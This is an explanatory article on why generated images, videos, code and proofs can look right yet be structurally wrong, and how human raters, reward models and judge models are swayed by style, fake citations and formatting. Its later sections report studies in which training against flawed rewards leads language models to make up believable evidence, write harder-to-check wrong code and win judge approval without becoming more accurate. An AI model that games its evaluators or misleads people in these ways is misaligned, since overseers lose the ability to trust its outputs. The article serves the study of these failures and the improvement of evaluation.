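# When AI outputs look right but are structurally wrong: how evaluators are misled and how evaluation can catch it

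## What does it mean for an output to look right but be wrong in structure?

Generative models are AI systems that produce images, videos, computer programs and written arguments. In every medium, their output can look correct to both people and grading software while breaking a relation it must satisfy to be what it appears to be.

A photorealistic picture of a sunlit room might show one chair's shadow running away from the window and the next chair's shadow running towards it. A single sun casts all shadows on a level floor in the same direction, so it could not have cast both. *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022) found similar errors in pictures of three cubes on a sunny pavement, made by DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image model that year. At first glance the shadows seemed to fit a single sun. But with one light source, lines from points on the shadows through the points on the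 cubes that cast them must meet in one place, and in these pictures they did not.

Suppose a generated video shows someone pouring juice from a jug into a glass. The juice bends and splashes as real juice does, but the glass never fills. In *PhyGround*, a benchmark for the physics of generated video, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) warn that liquid can flow plausibly yet disappear or come from nowhere.

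Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The function returns the middle entry without sorting the list first. The tests all use lists that are already in order, such as 1, 2, 3, so they pass. On the list 9, 1, 5, the function returns 1, but the median is 5.

One real example is a proof submitted to First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems and has experts referee the results. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the submission, which addressed a probability problem and came from the UCLA Moonshot Harness, a program that calls OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Parts of the submission were correct, but its main argument relied on a false comparison lemma. The referees built an explicit counterexample to the lemma, and all three recommended rejection.

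### Terms

*Surface plausibility* is how correct an output looks based on features anyone can notice without checking its content, such as sharpness, fluency, format and a confident tone. An output has a *structural error* when it violates the physical, causal or logical relations it must satisfy to be what it appears to be.

Physical relations hold between things in a scene, such as a lamp and a shadow, or the juice that leaves a jug and the juice that arrives in the glass. Causal relations hold between events. An effect needs a cause, and the cause has to come first. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a study of physical realism in generated video, shows a clip in which a piece of ice sprays water without any cause. Later in the same clip, the ice grows while it melts, which is a physical error. Logical relations hold between statements, or between a program's input and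 output.

Both text and pictures can break logical or physical rules. *GenPuzzle* (2026), a benchmark that has image models draw the solutions to puzzles, includes polished pictures in which the path through a maze crosses a wall, and Sudoku grids whose digits look plausible cell by cell but break the rule for a row or column. An *invariant* is a relation that must hold in every correct output, whatever its other details. The median function breaks one because its result can depend on the order of the list, which never affects the true median.

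An *evaluator* is whatever decides whether an output is good. It can be a person, a numerical metric, a test suite, a proof checker, or a *judge model*, which is a language or vision-language model that grades other models' outputs. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) separates two propositions about anything under evaluation. T is that it achieves its claimed target, and C is that it is convincing under the evaluation procedure. Evaluators observe C, but the purpose of evaluation is to determine T. A *false acceptance* occurs when an evaluator passes a wrong output, and a *false rejection* occurs when it fails a correct one.

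People readily accept wrong answers. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students judged answers by GPT, Claude and Gemini models to questions about digital circuits. On seven questions, no model's answer matched the official solution, but students still judged the answers correct 68% of the time, apparently because the explanations sounded plausible.

Judge models also miss structural errors in images that look right. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (Morita, Kitada and colleagues, 2026) used real photographs in which one object and its shadow had been mirrored but the background left alone, so the shadow no longer matched the light in the scene. It asked 21 vision-language models, one picture at a time, whether the shadow was physically consistent. The score averaged the share of correct shadows accepted and the share of wrong shadows rejected, so a judge that accepts everything gets 50%.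 The best model, GPT-5, got 52.7%, while people got 92.6%. When the correct and mirrored versions were shown side by side, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 63.0% and people got 90.9%. The tests accessed both models through their makers' interfaces in June 2026.

An evaluator can always eliminate one kind of error by making more of the other. If it rejects everything, it never passes a wrong output, but it also rejects every correct one. So a low false acceptance rate means little without the false rejection rate.

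### How the models produce their outputs

Most current image models use diffusion, which *Shedding Light* (Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues, 2026) calls the dominant approach to image synthesis and editing. The model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a picture remains. Video models typically do the same to a compressed representation of a clip that covers space and time. Language models, which write code and proofs, produce one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) summarises their training: they repeatedly predict the next token in a large body of mostly human text, and the training rewards good predictions.

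These procedures don't require the light to come from one place or the lemma to be true, but models still learn a good deal of structure. Giroux and colleagues had 16 image models paint grey spheres into photographs of indoor scenes where the direction of the light was known, then measured how far the light direction implied by each sphere's shading was from the true one. The median error ranged from about 11 degrees for FLUX.1 Fill, a model from November 2024, to about 35 degrees for Stable Diffusion 3.5. When a picture had room for two spheres, most of the models varied the light between them about as much as it varied in the real scene. Based on earlier studies of perception, Giroux and colleagues think most of the errors may be too small for people to notice. If so, a structural error may be invisible even to an attentive viewer.

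### Wrong facts and fake footage

A structural error differs from an isolated factual mistake. A model may write a sentence that is "grammatically perfect, semantically rich, and contextually appropriate, yet factually false" (*Plausibility as Failure*, 2025), for example by giving the wrong year of birth in a biography. Someone can correct the year and leave the rest of the page unchanged. Structural errors lie in how the parts fit together, so each part may be fine alone, as either chair in the sunlit room would be.

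The line between factual and structural errors is not perfectly sharp, because a wrong fact becomes a structural error when the rest of the output depends on it. On a geometry problem in First Proof's second batch, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author and deduced the answer from it in a few steps. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement the model had to prove. The false citation is a factual mistake, but it is also a structural one because the whole proof depends on it.

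Whether a person, a camera or a machine made an output is a separate question from whether its structure is right. Zhang and colleagues point out that genuine footage of melting ice becomes physically implausible when someone reverses it, because the water appears to freeze back into shape. Viewers can also wrongly judge unaltered footage to be impossible. To count these false rejections, Zhang and colleagues used equal numbers of real and generated clips in their study of ordinary viewers. Generated clips can also be physically correct. Their expert annotators found no violation in roughly 17% of the third-person clips from five models, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 Fast. Even a perfect detector of AI-made video would therefore not show whether the physics in a clip is right.

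### Why checking structure costs more than judging appearance

A glance shows that a picture is sharp or that a proof has numbered lemmas. But to notice that some juice has vanished in a video of it being poured, a viewer has to compare the jug in one frame with the glass in another, perhaps several seconds later. In a program, two conflicting lines may be in different files, and in a proof, the faulty step may depend on a definition many pages earlier.

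A single wrong step can invalidate a proof. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%. A reader who checks a few steps at random will almost certainly find no errors, but will have learned little about whether the whole proof is right. Rejecting a proof can be quick, since one counterexample is enough, but accepting it requires checking every step.

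Another case from First Proof shows how small a structural error can be. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro tried to prove that a random process has exactly one invariant measure, a probability distribution that the process leaves unchanged. It proved existence correctly, but for uniqueness it cited a known result as holding everywhere, when the result holds only almost everywhere (outside a set of measure zero). The submission described the everywhere version as the key point. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error, and all three referees recommended rejection.

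First Proof shows how much expert labor it takes to check proofs. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its ten proofs for 117 dollars in total. To grade the 39 proofs from all four systems, First Proof recruited 30 expert mathematicians and gave each proof to two or three of them. The Ramanujan Challenge, a contest on ten problems about mathematical constants that ran in July and August 2026, drew 228 submissions. They contained 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code, according to *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026).

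### Base rates

Fully checking outputs takes a lot of work, so people rely on evaluators that take less work but make mistakes. How far to trust such an evaluator depends on the *base rate*, the share of outputs that are correct before any evaluation.

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, 20 of them correct, and an evaluator accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. The evaluator accepts 18 correct outputs and 24 wrong ones, so 57% of the outputs it accepts are wrong. If 80 of the 100 outputs were correct, the same evaluator would accept 72 correct outputs and 6 wrong ones, and only 8% of the outputs it accepted would be wrong.

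| | 20 of 100 correct | 80 of 100 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 18 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 24 | 6 |
| Share of accepted outputs that is wrong | 57% | 8% |
| Correct outputs rejected | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 56 | 14 |
| Share of rejected outputs that is correct | 3% | 36% |

The same evaluator's acceptances are far more trustworthy in the second case, but its rejections are less trustworthy, because more than a third of the outputs it rejects are correct.

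Kamitani and Shirakawa give the general rule, which is Bayes's theorem in the form of odds:

odds of being correct, once accepted = odds beforehand × (share of correct outputs accepted ÷ share of wrong outputs accepted)

Here the ratio in brackets is 90 ÷ 30 = 3. If 20 of 100 outputs are correct, acceptance raises the odds that an output is correct from 1:4 to 3:4. If 80 are correct, the odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1. We can also use the rule to calculate how good an evaluator would have to be. If only 20% of outputs are correct and at most 10% of accepted outputs may be wrong, the odds must rise from 1:4 to 9:1, which requires a ratio of 36. An evaluator that accepts 90% of correct outputs could then accept at most 2.5% of wrong ones.

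Published error rates need care for the same reason. The 24 wrong outputs that pass in the first case are 30% of the wrong outputs, 24% of all outputs and 57% of the accepted ones, and a paper might report any of these as "the false positive rate". Sorani and colleagues tried Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna as judges of the code that accompanied proofs. False positives made up 23.6% of all the judges' verdicts, including those on correct code, so the share of faulty code that the judges passed must have been higher.

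Base rates vary widely between systems. First Proof's third batch, with results in October 2026, gave five systems the same ten research problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that referees counted 9 proofs as correct for ProofCouncil, 7 for GPT-6 Astra, 4 for MerLean, 3 for Siege (which runs on Claude Opus 5.5) and none for the open-weight system Humanize. These figures are rough because there were only ten problems, but an evaluator like the one above would be wrong in about 4% of its acceptances at ProofCouncil's base rate and in a third of them at MerLean's. A system can raise its base rate by withholding doubtful answers. Siege submitted nothing on five of the problems, and 3 of the 5 proofs it did submit were correct.

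Even when few outputs are correct, an evaluator's acceptances can still be reliable if it is strict enough. *QED* (2026), on a system that writes and checks proofs for open problems, reports that a verifier running on GPT-5.5 accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and that experts then accepted all 17. If the other 197 were all wrong, an evaluator that passes 30% of wrong outputs would have accepted about 59 of them. But 17 proofs is a small sample. Even if the verifier's acceptances were wrong 16% of the time, a sample of that size would contain no wrong proofs about one time in twenty. Expert review of the accepted proofs also cannot show how many correct ones the verifier rejected.

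Human referees also reason from base rates, sometimes openly. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026), a psychiatrist and not a mathematician, recounts submitting a long proof that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer did not look for an error, explaining that claimed proofs of this problem almost always hide a subtle mistake and that few number theorists would agree to search a long paper for it. The reviewer suggested writing the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Fukui spent months doing so with the help of AI coding agents. The last step exposed a claim that the manuscript had not proved and on which the whole argument depended. The reviewer could expect a gap from the base rate, but finding it required the formalisation.

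## Which surface features sway human raters and judge models?

People tend to judge a statement truer when it is easy to take in, an ease psychologists call *processing fluency*. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, a claim feels easier if, for example, the reader has encountered it before or the text stands out clearly from its background. Coherent arguments are also easier to follow, so the feeling is sometimes informative, but people notice it more readily than they notice its cause.

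Many experiments on fluency use repetition. Participants read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then rate the truth of a second list that mixes those statements with new ones. On average they rate the repeated statements as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. In both, people rated statements as truer the more often they had seen them.

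Repeating a statement makes people rate it as truer, and the effect is reliable but small. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, it found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would be rated truer than a new one about 60% of the time. An earlier meta-analysis, of studies up to 2006, put the effect between 0.39 and 0.50 standard deviations. The effect persists when people know the relevant facts or have an incentive to be accurate, but it does not appear consistently for extremely implausible statements.

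Fluency may not fully explain why repeated statements seem true. A rival account is that repetition strengthens the links between ideas in memory, and people judge truth by how well those ideas fit together. These experiments mostly use single sentences, such as trivia statements, which are very different from a generated proof or essay. Studies of AI outputs vary tone, length and layout directly.

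### What human raters miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up, then marked errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

The researchers found factual errors in 24.6% of the authoritative answers, while crowdworkers reported them in 2.2%. For the cautious answers, the figures were 12.5% and 7.1%. Crowdworkers therefore reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate when the writing was cautious, but at less than a tenth of it when the writing was authoritative.

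The true error rates differed too, partly because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style, and they knew what they were testing. Still, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide for these problems to explain easily.

Crowdworkers also let one fault affect how they judged another. Some of the answers they saw were responses to a different prompt, which made them irrelevant but no less factual. They still marked these answers down for factual errors, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

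Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, controlled the errors more tightly. GPT-4 wrote twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, varying length, language mistakes and factual errors, and Wu and Aji corrected the versions by hand where needed. Two judge models, a group of crowdworkers and 20 annotators with master's degrees then compared the versions in pairs. Wu and Aji summarise the results with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A version that wins more often gets a higher rating, and one rated 110 points above another has an expected score of about 65% against it.

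| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Annotators with master's degrees | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| About three minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| About three major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| No factual errors but bad grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

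The crowdworkers rated a long answer with three major errors above a short correct one. They rated answers with major errors almost the same as answers with minor ones, which suggests that few of them checked the facts. GPT-4 penalised major errors heavily, but it penalised bad grammar more. The better-educated annotators came closest to prioritising factual accuracy, though they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

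### Reward models and judges in 2024

A *reward model* scores answers. Developers use these scores to choose among candidate answers and to train language models, so any bias towards style can pass into the models they train. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on 1,327 prompts. Each prompt had a correct answer and a wrong one, both written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with markdown (headings, bold type and bullet points).

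For a prompt about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a sentence that correctly said the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong and lowered the score by 0.01. Adding a closing phrase about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

Each prompt has a correct and a wrong answer, both written in three styles, which gives nine comparisons. *Easy* comparisons give the correct answer the more elaborate style, *normal* ones give both answers the same style, and *hard* ones give the wrong answer the more elaborate style. The reward model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, picked the correct answer in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones. It scored 28.4% on hard comparisons in mathematics. Guessing would score 50%. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct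 showed the opposite bias, scoring 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had four general-purpose judge models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score answers overall and on style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness. Across the language models that wrote the answers, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.881 with correctness and 0.114 with conciseness. These correlations can't establish that style drove the verdicts, since a judge's overall assessment of an answer may also affect the style score it gives.

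Feuer and colleagues edited one language model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in every answer cut the model's score by 13%, while compressing the answers cut it by 63% and making them sarcastic cut it by 96%. Sarcasm hardly deserves seven times the penalty of a factual error, even if an answer with one wrong fact may still be mostly right. As an alternative to judge models, they assembled SOS-Bench from 19 existing tests of knowledge, safety and instruction following, all with known answers. Judge models' preferences did not correlate with results on these tests.

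### Newer judge models

Several studies from 2026 repeat such tests on newer judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in markdown and one in plain prose, and let them call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so an unbiased judge gets 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. Markdown can help readers, but two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose it only 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

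Studies disagree on whether length sways judge models. When Soumik expanded answers to nearly three times their length without improving the content, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred the longer version, with scores of 0.44 and 0.40, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found almost no link between length and verdict, with every correlation below 0.011.

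The two studies may disagree because they measured the bias differently. Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in many ways besides length, while Soumik's pairs isolated padding. A judge's preference for padding may be clear in Soumik's pairs but hidden by the other differences in ordinary pairs. The disagreement can't be due to newer models, because Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro appear in both studies. Norman and colleagues warn that their result, which comes from one set of judging instructions, does not mean the bias has gone.

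A judge's preference for a certain style is more dangerous when one answer is wrong than when both are equally good, because it can lead the judge to choose the wrong one. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this case by giving the wrong answer the more appealing style. In one test, the wrong answer sounded certain and the correct one hesitant. In another, the wrong answer had equations and step headings and the correct one was plain text. In a third, the wrong answer cited invented studies and institutions. Each test had 500 pairs, and the table gives the share in which the judge still chose the correct answer.

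| Judge | Confident wording | Professional formatting | Fake citations | Fake citations, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 97.6% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 92.8% | 91.2% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

Confidence and formatting mostly did not sway these judges, but fake citations misled all three. The confidence and citation tests used the same set of factual questions, so gaps in the judges' knowledge probably do not explain why the citations misled them. Warning the judge about citations beforehand helped more than asking it to review its verdict afterwards. In the reviews, the judge typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still labelled its original verdict unbiased.

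Fake citations can sometimes hurt the answer that contains them. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), when a fabricated citation changed a verdict, it counted against the answer with the citation 89% of the time. Gemma 4 26B A4B was also tested there and was among the most robust judges. Yin and colleagues added institutional references and scholarly jargon as well as citations, which may explain part of the difference. A judge's score on "authority bias" evidently depends a good deal on how the testers write the fake authority.

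Yin and colleagues used questions with settled answers, which a judge may already know. Judges have less knowledge to rely on when the content is new. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) introduces *SciStyleBench*, which presents the same scientific ideas in different writing styles. The style affects how judge models rate the ideas. Proofs are even harder to judge because every step matters.

### Persuasive wrong proofs

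*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can tell correct Lean proofs from wrong ones. It contains 250 pairs of proofs, in five groups of 50, and Lean's own checker determines which proof is right.

Two groups of wrong proofs rely directly on surface plausibility. For the first, Ulusan and colleagues took failed proofs by AI provers and had Claude Opus 4.5 add comments defending the faulty reasoning as if it were correct. Lean ignores comments, so they cannot repair a proof. For the second, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote long proofs that look sophisticated and have many intermediate lemmas, but Lean rejects these proofs. A third group, useful for comparison, consists of correct proofs made wrong by a single small change, such as a swapped hypothesis.

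Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to choose the correct proof both times, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Judge | One small change | Added justification | Long and elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 52% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26% | 40% | 36% |
| Selene-1-70B | 44% | 44% | 20% |
| CompassJudger-14B | 28% | 34% | 2% |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 16% | 40% | 0% |

The first two are general-purpose models from late 2025, and the other three were trained specifically to judge. Claude Opus 4.5 did better on both kinds of dressed-up proof than on small changes, so its main difficulty seems to have been checking Lean, however the proof was presented. The results also cannot isolate the effect of the comments, because the judges did not see the same failed proofs without them.

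The specialised judges' results on long proofs look more like a preference for length or apparent sophistication than a habit of always choosing whichever proof comes first, which could also produce a score near zero. A judge with that habit would change its choice when the order was swapped, but CompassJudger-14B chose the same proof in both orders in 76.0% of all 250 pairs. It chose the correct proof both times in 35.2% of pairs, and therefore the wrong one both times in about 41%. The same subtraction gives about 5% for Claude Opus 4.5.

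### Adjusting rankings for style

Many public rankings of language models are based on preferences between pairs of answers. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, people see answers from two models and vote for the better one. A statistical model then uses the votes to estimate an ability score for each language model. If voters like long, formatted answers, a model can climb the ranking by writing them. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced an adjustment for length and markdown, which changed the ranking.

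The adjustment adds style to the equation that predicts each vote:

log-odds that A beats B = (ability of A − ability of B) + coefficient × (style of A − style of B)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 0 means an even contest. The abilities and the coefficient are estimated together from the votes. If there are several style features, such as length and the number of headings, each has its own coefficient.

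Suppose A and B have equal ability, but A's answers are longer by 2 standard deviations and the coefficient for length is 0.25. The log-odds that A wins are 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The odds are e^0.5, or about 1.65 to 1, so A wins 1.65 ÷ 2.65 = 62% of the votes. Without the style term, A would be rated about 87 points above B on the Elo scale that Wu and Aji used. Adding the term removes that gap.

The same scale gives a rough estimate of how much style affected the choices of Skywork's reward model on RM-Bench. With matched styles, the model chose the correct answer 74.7% of the time, so being correct multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 3. Comparing the easy and hard results gives about the same factor for the more elaborate style. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, the two effects nearly cancelled out.

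The adjustment removes only the style effects that someone has measured. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added emojis and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that also adjusts for loading time. Votes won by invented citations would still count as ability unless someone added a feature for them. The adjustment can also remove too much. If longer answers win partly because they are more complete, the length coefficient may absorb some of that advantage. Arena similarly warns that emotional tone may be correlated with answer quality.

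The adjustment also cannot detect wrong content. Suppose two models write answers of the same length, format and tone, but one regularly relies on theorems that do not exist. If voters do not notice, each model wins half the votes. The style difference is zero, so the adjustment leaves the models tied.

### When style is a reasonable cue

Paying attention to style can still be reasonable. Hassan and Barber note that fluency and truth often go together, so people learn to treat fluency as a sign of truth. People can also learn the opposite association. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants came to associate fluency with falsehood, and the illusory truth effect reversed. A busy reader who trusts a well-organised proof over a muddled one may be using a sound rule, at least when careful authors write most of the well-organised proofs.

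By Bayes's theorem, good organisation is evidence that a proof is correct only if correct proofs are well organised more often than wrong ones. Suppose 80% of correct proofs and 40% of wrong ones are well organised. Good organisation then doubles the odds that a proof is correct. If authors start using a language model that organises every proof well, both figures rise to 100%, and good organisation is no longer evidence of correctness. A reader who still relies on it will trust too many proofs.

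An authoritative tone was a misleading cue in Hosking and colleagues' study, where the authoritative answers contained more factual errors than the cautious ones. *Plausibility as Failure* found that human evaluators became worse at recognising errors as answers became more fluent and plausible.

On RM-Bench, Skywork's reward model picked the correct answer 89.0% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style, 46.6% when the wrong answer did, and 74.7% when the styles matched. At these rates, its preference for elaborate answers improves accuracy only if the correct answer is the more elaborate one in more than about two-thirds of pairs. If style is unrelated to correctness, the correct answer is the more elaborate one in only half the pairs, and accuracy is about 68%, lower than when the styles match.

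## How do training and selection make wrong outputs more convincing?

Language models first learn by imitating text. Developers then usually train them further to score well with an evaluator. Many systems also generate several answers and keep one that an evaluator accepts. Each of these steps can favour wrong outputs that look right.

### Imitation

Next-token prediction is a form of imitation. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, give the formula for the stage in which a model imitates chosen answers to prompts:

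loss = −average of ln(probability the model gives to the chosen answer)

Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to an answer. That probability is the product of the answer's token probabilities, so the loss is a sum, and every token contributes to it by the same rule, whether or not the argument depends on that token.

Suppose a proof is valid only if one particular word is right, and the model gives the right word a probability of 0.5. Raising that probability to 1 would lower the loss by ln 2, or about 0.69. Raising the probability of each of 100 ordinary words from 0.50 to 0.51 would lower the loss by about 1.98. The small improvement in ordinary words therefore lowers the loss almost three times as much as fixing the word that decides whether the proof is valid.

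Training often teaches image models to reduce squared error, averaged over the pixels of a picture or over a compressed version of it. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a chair's shadow covers 1% of the picture and is 0.3 darker than the floor. If the model puts the shadow on the wrong side of the chair, 2% of the pixels are off by 0.3, and the average squared error is 0.02 × 0.3² = 0.0018. If the shadow is in the right place but the whole picture is 0.05 too bright, the error is 0.05² = 0.0025. By this measure, the picture that is too bright is worse, even though its lighting is consistent.

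Models still learn some structure this way, but getting a relation right can bring far less gain than matching typical appearance.

Imitating answers that people like can also make a model less truthful. Li and colleagues trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on preferred answers and tested them on 817 multiple-choice questions about facts. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% over the full training process, and most of the drop came from the imitation stage. The models were small and the questions tested factual truth, so the result is only indirect evidence about structural errors.

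### Optimisation against an evaluator

Reinforcement learning makes outputs more likely if they earn a higher reward. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward stands in for human judgment. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. It usually treats the log-odds that people prefer answer A to answer B as the reward of A minus the reward of B, much as Arena's ranking treats the abilities of two models. The language model then learns to maximise roughly this quantity:

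average of [reward − β × ln(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the old model)]

The β term penalises the model for drifting far from where it started. The formula has no term for correctness, so correctness affects training only as far as the reward tracks it.

The share of outputs that an evaluator accepts has two parts:

share accepted = accuracy × (share of correct outputs accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong outputs accepted)

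Training can raise the reward by making the model more accurate or by making its wrong outputs more likely to be accepted. When the reward rises but the intended performance does not, researchers call this *reward hacking* or over-optimisation.

### Wen and colleagues' experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes wrong outputs more convincing to human evaluators. In the question-answering half of the study, a model based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming half, a model based on Deepseek-Coder-7B solved algorithmic problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and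 could write and run their own tests. Each half used 250 questions, and evaluators received higher pay for correct verdicts.

Wen and colleagues used three training rewards. The first was a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, and the second was a reward model trained on human judgments of the question-answering task. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so the third reward imitated how evaluators check programs. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

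| Training reward | Change in human approval | Human evaluation error | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Question answering, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Evaluation error includes both false acceptances and false rejections. The last column compares the same questions before and after training, using only those the model got wrong both times.

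After training, the question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and made up more believable evidence. The trained programming model's wrong code had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they were not simply putting in less effort.

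As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The study covers only two kinds of task and two small models. The evaluators for each task all had the same level of skill, and they judged outputs right or wrong under time pressure.

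### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the original study's code and found serious problems in the question-answering half. The training code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages. In a rerun of the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

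They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original decline therefore depended partly on the model or the prompts.

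The original team replied that they limited the information by design, since real evaluators cannot read everything. Their paper does not mention the cut passages, though, so readers would reasonably assume the set-up was ordinary RLHF. The models still misled the people in the study. But when a model cannot find the right answer and its reward model cannot recognise it, training can improve little except the model's argument.

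The programming results are less certain. Chandna and colleagues found that training had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not retrain the programming model or repeat either human study.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes another case in which ratings rewarded something other than accuracy. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the evaluator's top rating, up 48% from before. On the study's Marketplace benchmark, unverified claims, empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with true statements) also became more common.

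### Judge models as the reward

Experiments from 2026 replace the human evaluator with a judge model, which makes long training runs affordable. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had the small model Qwen3-4B answer grade-school maths problems and judge its own answers without a reference solution. Zhou suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep accuracy low. Before training, the judge accepted 96.4% of correct answers and 65.1% of wrong ones, and 20.9% of answers were correct. The formula above gives the total share accepted:

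0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716

After two rounds of training on the judge's verdicts, the judge accepted 93.8% of answers, while accuracy was still about 20%. In the mildest of three runs, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to 90.6%. The new wrong answers also misled judges from other model families more often. Gemma-3-12B accepted 92% of them, up from 76% of the old ones, and Llama-3.1-8B accepted 57%, up from 48%. The new wrong answers were shorter on average than the old ones, so padding does not explain the effect.

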